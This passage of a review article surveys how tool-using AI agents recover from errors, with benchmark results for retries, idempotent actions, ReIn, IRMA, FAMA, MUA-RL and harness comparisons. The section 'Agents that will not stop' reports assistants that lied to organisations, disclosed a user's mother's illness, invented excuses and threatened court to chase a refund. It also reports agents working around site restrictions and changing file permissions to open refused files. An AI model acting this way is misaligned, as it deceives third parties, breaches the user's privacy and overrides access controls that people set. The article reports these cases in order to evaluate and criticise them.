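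A second model can catch some false answers. Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 watch the agents, while code checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in the tool results and recalculated totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But when the data was incomplete, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The second model became active only after a visible error, and recalculating a total from the same incomplete rows doesn't reveal that others are missing.

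### What a retry can cure

A retry helps only if something has changed since the last attempt. The table lists the advice Kaynar and colleagues gave their monitoring model and adds one case, the lost reply.

| Fault | Will the same call work later? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, overloaded server, locked database | Often | Retry once or twice, then try another source or report the problem |
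| No permission, login required | No | Use a source the agent may access, or report the problem |
| Wrong file name | No | Look up the right name |
| Incomplete or garbled data | Seldom | Retry once, then treat the data as missing |
| A write action whose reply is lost | It may already have worked | Look up the record before doing anything else |

In the tests, a temporary fault had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so two retries would succeed 75% of the time and three would succeed 87.5% of the time. A real server may stay down for an hour, and then several quick retries would help no more than one.

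A lost reply is the most dangerous case for an agent that changes records. Suppose the agent issues a refund and the connection drops before the tool replies. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists three things a program can do while the outcome is unknown: send the call again, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it. Sending it again may refund the customer twice, carrying on may leave her with no refund, and undoing it may reverse a refund that never happened.

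Ordinary software engineering has remedies for this, which Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested by replaying recorded tool calls from language models while a program caused crashes. The full system worked as follows:

1. It gave each action a fixed identifier and wrote the action to a log before sending it.
2. The receiving system refused to carry out a second action with the same identifier.
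3. After a crash, the program asked the receiving system whether the action had taken place.

Each of three simpler systems repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full system never did. Without the third safeguard, the system still never repeated the action, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the program could not determine whether it had happened. Preventing a double refund is thus a separate problem from finding out whether the customer has been paid. The safeguards also slow the system down, and the full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. They also require the cooperation of the receiving system, which prompting the agent cannot provide.

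A program can also set the order of repairs. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the program retries temporary errors, then prompts the model for an alternative. If both fail, it undoes the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others, and gives the model a report to use in making a new plan.

### Training on planted faults

Agents can also be trained to recover from errors. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted failures into recorded tool-use runs, had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, and trained four open models on more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. When an error occurs in use, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and applies the action recommended for it.

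With Gemma 3 12B, the agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75%. It falsely claimed success in about 17% of failures, down from 71%. The average task took 3.2 steps instead of 2.1, which seems a modest drawback.

Much of the improvement came from the bank of known failures, since recovery fell to 61.4% without it. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the test partly measures how well a model has learned to do what GPT-5 recommends. The paper's evidence on unfamiliar errors is hard to assess because, for all four models, it reports the same recovery rates for them as in its main results. The experiment shows that small models can learn standard responses to visible faults, but it provides less evidence about silent ones.

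### Users who change their minds

When a customer says "actually, make that Thursday", the old date stays in the agent's context and can still affect its actions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks into conversations in which the user revised or withdrew parts of the request. In 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. On a separate test, keeping an explicit record of the current requirements raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found the same problem on websites, where six strong models often kept acting on assumptions the user had already corrected.

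An agent that has only looked things up can adapt to a correction with almost no extra work. After a write action, the amount of extra work depends on whether the agent can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes.

| Class | Example | If the user changes his mind |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Can be undone exactly | Creating a file | Delete it |
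| Can be made good at a cost | Booking a ticket | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Cannot be undone | A settled payment | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

The last entry follows from the definition, so a better model cannot change it, but a good method can avoid throwing away useful work. Zhai and colleagues' method goes back to the point just before the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before it, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting again while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

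The class of an action depends on the agent's tools as well as on the action. A shop could easily reverse Rossi's keyboard exchange, but his agent had no tool for it. Under the same retail policy, once the agent changes the items in an order that has not yet shipped, it can no longer modify or cancel that order. If the customer then decides to cancel, the agent cannot help, even though it did what she first asked.

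This is why, after a wrong write action, the only correct option may be to escalate the case to a human, who may have access or authority that the agent lacks. Further attempts by the agent are likely to make things worse. For instance, if the agent can no longer exchange an item and returns it instead, the human has two errors to reverse.

### ReIn: planting a recovery thought

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model could help an agent recover from errors without retraining the agent or changing its standing instructions. Their method, ReIn (Reasoning Inception), adds a thought to the agent's context, where it can influence the next step as the agent's own thoughts do.

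At the start of the agent's turn, the second model reads the conversation, the list of tools, and a set of error definitions with a recovery plan for each. If it finds an error, it writes a short paragraph that explains the problem and what to do. The program inserts this paragraph into the agent's record as if it were the agent's own reasoning, and the agent continues alone.

The researchers wrote six faulty openings for each of 98 τ-bench sessions (27 airline and 71 retail), for a total of 588 contexts. In half, the customer made an ambiguous request, with an unclear "that", a sentence with several readings, or a contradiction. In the other half, the customer asked for something the agent could not do, such as selecting seats or booking a rental car. Each opening had three messages. After an ambiguous request, the agent misunderstood and the customer complained vaguely, for example "That's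 not what I meant." After an unsupported request, the agent skipped the part it could not do and the customer asked whether it was available.

The agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both older models. Without ReIn, they succeeded on almost none of the ambiguous requests and about 20% of the unsupported ones. Planting a thought improved the results with every model tested in the role of second model, including one with only 3 billion parameters. It also helped with two kinds of error that the researchers had left out of the second model's definitions.

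The near-zero result mostly reflects how the researchers defined success, rather than an inability to recover from misunderstandings. For an ambiguous request, the agent had to achieve the customer's goal and also file an internal report about the ambiguity. The researchers had added the reporting tool for this experiment. The agent's standing instructions did not mention it, and only the tool's description explained when to use it. The report went into a log and did nothing for the customer, so an agent that apologised, asked the right question and completed the order still scored zero if it did not file the report. The standing instructions did cover transfers to a human, the required ending for unsupported requests, and the researchers suggest that this is why agents scored higher on those requests.

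Some of the published failures look like good service. One customer felt ill and wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The planted thought was to transfer her, but the agent offered her a choice between a transfer and a cancellation under her travel insurance, and she chose to cancel. In another case, the agent explained that it could not create wish lists and continued with the lamp exchange the customer had also requested. Both counted as failures because the agent did not transfer the customer.

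For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the agent the same information without ReIn, by putting the error definitions and recovery plans in its standing instructions. Separately, they had the agent criticise and revise its own reply. Both approaches helped, but ReIn helped more. This is the best evidence for ReIn, because the agent without it also knew what it was supposed to do.

ReIn's success rate was 0% when the plan came without a tool. In this version, the agent only had to begin its reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience" and then achieve the customer's goal. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent gives its standing instructions priority over a planted thought, and that a matching tool gets around this. That may be right, but they tried only one phrase with one model, and an agent that apologised in other words would also have been counted as a failure.

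Even with ReIn, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 5, 7 and 7 sessions in three runs on the 27 airline sessions with several possible readings. The scores also combine filing the report with achieving the goal, so they do not show how many more customers got what they wanted. The experiment did not test recovery from a wrong write action like Rossi's exchange, because the agent's initial mistake was only something it had said and no record had changed.

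### Agents that will not stop

An agent can also fail by continuing when it should give up. This differs from the repetition loops described earlier, because the agent keeps finding new things to try.

Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test of six personal assistants in October. In the scenario, a user's train was cancelled and she was a week late for the 28-day deadline to claim a £350 refund. No refund was possible, but she told her assistant to try everything, said she didn't care what it took, and then became unavailable. The assistants could read the live web, but a simulator intercepted and answered all their messages.

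Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 found an email in the user's inbox from her sick mother, told five organisations about the illness and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete the bank's identity checks. Three of the six models threatened court proceedings. Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve simulated weeks and made no such threat.

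The user had asked for persistence, so the number of messages alone doesn't prove that an assistant disobeyed her. Giving up also didn't end a run, because the program kept waking the assistant until it got a refund or reached a limit on time or resources. But all six assistants worked under these conditions, and Opus 5.5 remained restrained. The user's instruction also didn't authorise lies or the disclosure of her mother's illness. Each model had only one run, so the results show what these assistants can do but not how often they do it.

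Anthropic reported a related problem outside simulations in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Persistence of this kind can look like skill in a recovery benchmark. Kaynar and colleagues ran an extra test in which agents could change the permissions on a file that the system had refused to open. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The restriction was only an obstacle in the benchmark, but in a company someone may have restricted the file on purpose. An agent that cannot tell whether a restriction is deliberate should ask whoever controls the file.

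A cap on attempts would have limited the number of emails Grok sent, but it would not have protected the mother's privacy, because a single email was enough to reveal her illness. An agent's attempts to repair an error should also require the same permissions and confirmations as the original task.

### What a good handover contains

Transferring a customer to a human is useful only if the human can do something the agent cannot. Under τ-bench's airline policy, even a human employee cannot change the number of passengers on a booking. The agent should explain that rule rather than make the customer wait in a queue to hear the same refusal.

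Kim and colleagues recommend that the agent tell the customer what it cannot do, suggest alternatives, and pass on a structured summary of the conversation and the customer's aim. One of their transcripts shows that such a summary can omit an offer the agent has made. Noah Muller, a simulated customer, wanted compensation for a delayed flight and insisted that three people had travelled on his booking, though the record showed one. The agent offered him a $100 certificate, although it had just quoted a rate of $50 per passenger. It later transferred him with a clear note that gave his identity, the booking, his request and the disagreement over passengers. The note did not mention the certificate, so the employee would learn about it from the customer.

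A handover note should describe the customer's problem and state what the agent has changed, what it has promised, and what it tried without success, with the exact error message. It should separate facts the agent has checked from those it has only been told. If a reply was lost, the note should describe the outcome as unknown, so that the employee checks whether a refund went through before issuing another.

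A good note for Rossi's order could have been short: "The customer wants to exchange the keyboard and the thermostat. The agent submitted only the keyboard, which changed the order's status to 'exchange requested', and the system now rejects the thermostat. Please add the thermostat to the exchange or reopen the order. The customer did not know that only one exchange was possible."

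## What changes to prompts, structure and training achieve

A good handover limits the damage after an agent has failed. To prevent failures, developers can change the agent's prompt, add other models and programs around it, or train the model itself. Some remedies address a single problem, such as the order of steps (PolicyGuide) or recovery from errors (ReIn). Others aim to reduce broken rules, misread requests and unrepaired errors together.

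Changes to an agent's prompts, structure or training can raise its average success (pass^1), its consistency or both. Dividing pass^5 by pass^1 helps to tell these apart. This "repeat rate" is the chance that an agent would succeed on all four further attempts at a task after succeeding once. It tends to rise with average success, so it is most useful for comparing methods with a similar pass^1.

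### Function calling against text

In 2024, Yao and colleagues compared three forms of the loop on τ-bench. Function calling beat ReAct in text format, and ReAct beat a text agent that acted without writing thoughts. Giving function-calling agents a "think" tool, which only records a thought, did not improve the results.

In tests by Mishra and colleagues with GPT-4o, function calling raised average success across the two domains from 45.7% to 51.4%, and pass^5 from 20.3% to 23.0%. The repeat rate was about 45% with either format, so function calling did not make the agent noticeably more consistent.

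The advantage depends on the model. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on four open Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the models completed 26.3% of airline tasks with text ReAct and 18.6% with function calling. On retail tasks, the averages were 31.0% and 28.0%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, completed 43.5% of retail tasks with ReAct and only 19.7% with function calling. A format probably helps only if the model's training covered it well.

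### The "think" tool

The think tool did help a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) reports the model's τ-bench results with the tool, with extended thinking (reasoning before responding), and with neither.

| Setting | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
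| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool with a tailored prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | not tested | not tested |

On airline tasks, the tool alone raised average success by 7 percentage points but left pass^5 unchanged. With the tailored prompt, pass^5 more than tripled. (The post's text gives slightly different averages, 57.0% for the best setting and 37.0% for the baseline.)

The prompt instructed Claude to stop after each tool result, list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information it needed, and verify the planned action. It also included two worked examples, one checking the conditions for cancelling a ticket and the other calculating baggage fees for each membership tier. The cancellation and baggage rules are the airline rules a model is least likely to guess. Anthropic did not test the same prompt with extended thinking or without the tool, so the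 gain may come more from the instructions than from the tool.

At the time, extended thinking took place before the response and not between tool calls, and the tool made up for this. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases. Newer Claude models can think between tool calls, but according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, they decide whether a request needs thought, and at lower effort settings they may skip it on easy ones. A request to cancel a ticket can look easy, so if a developer chooses a low setting to save money, the model may take a write action without thinking first.

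### IRMA: reminders before each decision

IRMA, the system that Mishra and colleagues built in 2025, changes what the agent reads instead of checking what it does. When the customer writes, the system works as follows:

1. A program stores the message with the customer's earlier ones, so that the original request stays in view. This step needs no language model.
2. A language model writes a short checklist of the policy rules that apply. If the customer is only answering a question from the agent, it writes none.
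3. Another language model suggests a few relevant tools, with a one-line explanation of each.
4. The agent receives the stored messages, the checklist and the suggestions along with the new message.

The agent's instructions follow a method called FACT (follow-up question acting). They tell it to ask for missing information before it calls a tool, to refuse placeholder values such as "XXX", and to point out any conflict between the customer's claims and the records.

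In Yusuf Rossi's case, the stored messages would have kept "a couple of exchanges" visible to the agent at step 8. The checklist would have been less dependable because Rossi's "yes" answered a question. The system would have written no new rules at that moment, and the agent would have had to remember any rules from his opening message.

Mishra and colleagues compared IRMA with self-reflection and the two plain formats. In their version of self-reflection, the program holds back each proposed tool call while one model retrieves the relevant rules and another checks the call against them. The checker can flag a problem only once, to limit delays. All agents ran on GPT-4o. The table shows average scores across the two domains, with faulty tasks included.

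| Method | pass^1 | pass^5 | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 45.7% | 20.3% | 44% |
| Self-reflection | 47.9% | 19.1% | 40% |
| Function calling | 51.4% | 23.0% | 45% |
| IRMA | 51.8% | 33.7% | 65% |

IRMA thus improved consistency but left average success almost unchanged. On retail tasks it succeeded slightly less often than function calling (58.3% against 60.5%), but it solved 43 of the 115 tasks on all five attempts, while function calling solved 30. Excluding the tasks that each agent solved every time, IRMA succeeded in about 33% of attempts and function calling in about 47%. IRMA's failures were therefore concentrated in fewer tasks, which makes them easier to find in testing, as with Claude Opus 5.

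Self-reflection did slightly better than ReAct on average and slightly worse at pass^5. *Finding the Right Fit*, a 2026 comparison of agent programs, reports that agents repair errors successfully when the program returns a usable signal, but that final checks against criteria they wrote themselves often miss real errors. This may explain the result, because the self-reflection checker had the written rules but, like the agent, had to judge for itself whether the call obeyed them.

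The abstract of the IRMA paper gives larger leads for IRMA at pass^5 than the table above: 16.1 percentage points over ReAct, 12.7 over function calling and 19.1 over self-reflection. These figures exclude faulty tasks. On all tasks, the leads are 13.4, 10.7 and 14.6 points respectively. The paper also says that removing faulty tasks widened the lead over function calling from 10 to 16.1 points, but its detailed results show a lead of about 12.6 points over function calling and 16.1 over ReAct after the removal.

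Of the 50 airline tasks, the agent solved 8 on all five attempts with the stored messages alone, 7 with the checklist alone and 5 with the tool suggestions alone. Plain function calling solved 10, the messages and checklist together solved 11, and the full system solved 15. The modules evidently work better in combination, but the differences are only a handful of tasks.

Asking questions first helped within IRMA. Replacing its FACT instructions with the standard ReAct prompt, with everything else unchanged, lowered airline success from 45.2% to 40.0% and pass^5 from 30.0% to 22.0%. But adding FACT to ordinary function calling lowered performance by 12%. The format may be the cause, since FACT has the model write out "Thought" and "Action" as text, which conflicts with the structured calls it was trained to produce. FACT also ranks follow-up questions above acting on assumptions, and the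 paper does not report how many of the agent's questions were unnecessary.

### FAMA: helpers chosen from past failures

IRMA gives every agent the same help. FAMA, from the same research group, first finds out what a particular model gets wrong:

1. The agent attempts the tasks without help.
2. For each failed run, four language-model analysts each look for one type of error: a broken rule, a misread tool result, a misunderstood context, or an unfinished request.
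3. An orchestrating model compares their findings with the full record and names the main cause. It allows for mistakes from which the agent recovered.
4. Another model chooses the smallest set of helpers that addresses this cause.
5. The agent attempts the tasks again with the recommended helpers.

The available helpers include the three from IRMA, as well as a planner, a model that checks decisions, and one that simplifies long tool results. On τ-bench, the system mostly recommended stored messages and the rule checklist. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, it recommended the planner and the decision checker.

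The table averages the results for the four Qwen models, all with thinking turned off.

| Method | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 18.6% | 8.5% | 28.0% | 9.3% |
| ReAct | 26.3% | 14.5% | 31.0% | 12.9% |
| IRMA | 29.3% | 12.0% | 30.8% | 10.6% |
| FAMA | 32.6% | 19.5% | 39.3% | 16.9% |

FAMA raised both average success and pass^5. Its repeat rate on retail tasks (43%) was about the same as ReAct's (42%), so the higher pass^5 there mostly reflects a higher average. IRMA's pass^5 was lower than ReAct's in both domains, although IRMA had greatly improved GPT-4o's pass^5. With Qwen3-32B, IRMA cut retail success from 38.0% to 26.9%.

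The airline scores deserve little weight because every average in the table is below the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing. The retail results are more informative, but Saeidi and colleagues chose the helpers by studying failures on the same tasks they later tested on. They also used τ-bench to find the best number of stored messages, which was six for retail and two for airline. A fair test would use one set of tasks to choose the helpers and another to measure success.

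The researchers repeated the whole procedure on other domains. In a telehealth test with 20 tasks, ReAct or function calling had a higher average than FAMA with three of the four models, by one or two percentage points. On 30 ACEBench tasks, the helpers raised Qwen2.5-72B's success from 23.3% to 50.0%, a gain of eight tasks. These results show that FAMA can adapt to a new domain once it has failures from that domain to analyse, but not that a set of helpers chosen in one domain works in another.

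The helpers also slow the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an airline task took 60 seconds with plain ReAct, 91 with FAMA and 150 with IRMA. The helpers produced about 30% of the generated text with FAMA and at least half with IRMA. Both systems ran their helpers on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, so a company that chooses a 4-billion-parameter agent to save money would still have to run a model 18 times its size.

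Using the model's own thinking was slower still, at 221 seconds per airline task. Saeidi and colleagues argue that FAMA is the better choice for small models because long thoughts fill the context. They counted every run that exceeded the token limit as a failure, which is reasonable for the systems they tested but gives little evidence about models with much larger context windows.

### Training with a simulated customer

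Reinforcement learning can build some of these habits into the model. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 models in conversations with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. Earlier training methods for tool use mostly used fixed requests, so the model never had to ask anyone for information.

The models first learned from about 2,000 example conversations in nine settings. In the second stage, the model attempted each task eight times and received a reward r of 1 for completing it and 0 otherwise. The training method, called GRPO, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

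score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with positive scores and less likely to repeat what it did in attempts with negative scores. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 0.38 and the failure about −2.65. If all eight succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Most of the learning therefore comes from tasks that the model solves inconsistently.

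The table gives average success for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking off throughout.

| Test | Before training | After the examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| BFCL-V3, multi-turn function calls | 19.6% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| ACEBench, agent tasks | 72.5% | 76.6% | 82.5% |

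The retail and airline gains are large, but the reinforcement learning used those same tasks, so the scores measure how much the model learned about them, not how it would handle new ones. In telecom, which was new, the model improved on the original by only 3.5 percentage points. The smaller models gained about the same. The example conversations alone had made all three models worse at telecom, but reinforcement learning more than reversed the loss.

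Without the examples, reinforcement learning raised telecom success to almost the same level (28.1%) but left the BFCL-V3 score at about 19%. Practice in two domains alone therefore did not teach the model to use unfamiliar tools. On BFCL-V3 requests with a missing parameter, the examples raised success from 20.0% to 28.5%. The conversations with a simulated customer added only 1.5 points, even though they gave the model practice in asking questions.

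During training, the share of tasks that Zhao and colleagues' models solved on all eight attempts rose, and the share that they always failed fell. This is good evidence that the models became more consistent on familiar tasks, although Zhao and colleagues do not report pass^k.

The reward omits the same behavior as τ-bench's scoring, and more. Zhao and colleagues removed the requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it hindered learning. A model trained this way gets no extra reward for asking for confirmation before a return or explaining a refusal. During training, the models also used the think tool, the calculator and transfers to a human less often. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but the models may also have learned to avoid transfers because they seldom earned a reward, even when a customer needed one.

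Later work suggests that such gains also depend on the program the model trains in. *Finding the Right Fit* describes Polar, a system that trains a model inside existing coding agents without modifying them. One Qwen model gained 22.6 points when it trained in OpenAI's Codex but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the agent made for it, probably because it had little left to learn about that agent.

### One model in several harnesses

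A harness is the program around the model that runs the loop, presents the tools, manages the context and handles errors. In several comparisons from 2026, the same models ran in different harnesses, mainly on programming and office work.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on general tasks. No harness was best for all ten models, and GLM-5.3's rate of fully completed tasks varied by 13.5 percentage points depending on the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which covers long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore did better than GLM-5.1 in Claude Code but worse in Codex.

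*Finding the Right Fit* cites a finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. In *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1% on terminal tasks in a harness designed for small models and 25.0% in OpenHands, a general one. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.1 show the opposite pattern, so strength alone does not predict sensitivity. Models also do not always do best in their own developer's harness. GPT-5.5 did better in Hermes, an independent harness, than in OpenAI's Codex.

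Other comparisons show gaps of similar size. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2 and found that the best harness depended on the model. MiniMax averaged 18.0 points more in one harness than in another. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), collected leaderboard results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for 20 models, each run in at least three harnesses. The typical model's best and worst results were 13.6 points apart. Different teams submitted those results, so their settings may have differed in other ways too.

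*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that such gaps undermine model rankings. Under one standard harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a software benchmark. In separate tests, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68% in a harness made for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one, though some of that gap reflects the value of suitable tools.

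Two of these comparisons report both the best and the average of several attempts, which helps separate ability from consistency. In *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek had its highest average in the harness DeepAgents, but its best of four attempts was equally good in another harness, Pi. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in three harness settings on long AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 across the settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages varied more, and Kimi's was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. Each model could do nearly the same work in any harness, but did it more consistently in a suitable one. The ranking of the models never changed, which is some evidence against the argument that harness differences make rankings meaningless.

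None of these tests involved a customer with a vague request or a database protected by a policy. They also compared complete harnesses, which differ in their prompts, tools and context management, so they don't show which part made the difference. In the research on customer service, by contrast, Mishra and colleagues could add or remove one module at a time, but they used older models and far fewer tasks.

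### Will stronger models make the structure unnecessary?

The think tool's history supports the view that developers should wait for better models instead of building scaffolding around weak ones. In 2025 the tool and a tailored prompt gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a large advantage, but within a year Anthropic recommended the model's built-in thinking instead. Princeton's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* records 56.0% for the reasoning model o4-mini, with ordinary tool calling and no helpers. The o4-mini result comes from a single run, but it is close to the 58.4% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached with the tool and the prompt.

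More recent models need even less help on some tasks. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GLM-5.2 scored 95.1% on phone support, which leaves little for workflow guidance to improve. Unneeded help can also do harm, as IRMA did with Qwen3-32B.

The opposing view is that rules and checks must sit outside the model, however capable it is, because even a model that is right 95% of the time can't guarantee that it will handle an airline's next refund correctly. PolicyGuide more than tripled the share of telecom tasks that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, completed on all four attempts. High scores on phone support were also achieved with cooperative customers, and Qwen3.7-Plus did far worse with more difficult ones.

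Distinguishing reminders from controls resolves much of the disagreement. The think tool's prompt, IRMA's checklist and FAMA's helpers are reminders, which give the model useful text and rely on it to act accordingly. A better model can produce the same text in its own reasoning, so these aids should become less useful as models improve. Reasoning cannot replace a control, which can refuse a cancellation because the booking record is too old, or recognise a repeated refund by its identifier even if the agent is sure that the first one failed.

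Controls can also do harm, since ToolGuard halved the agent's success on permitted airline changes. Training may reduce this harm if it teaches the agent to respond properly when a program blocks a call. MUA-RL did not test this, and its reward would need to change first, because it depends only on the final database and not on the steps the agent took.

A company can test each reminder by running its own tasks several times with and without it, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. Average success alone would be misleading. IRMA raised GPT-4o's average success by only 0.4 percentage points over function calling, which would hardly have seemed worth the delay, but it raised the number of tasks solved every time from 40 to 58 out of 165.
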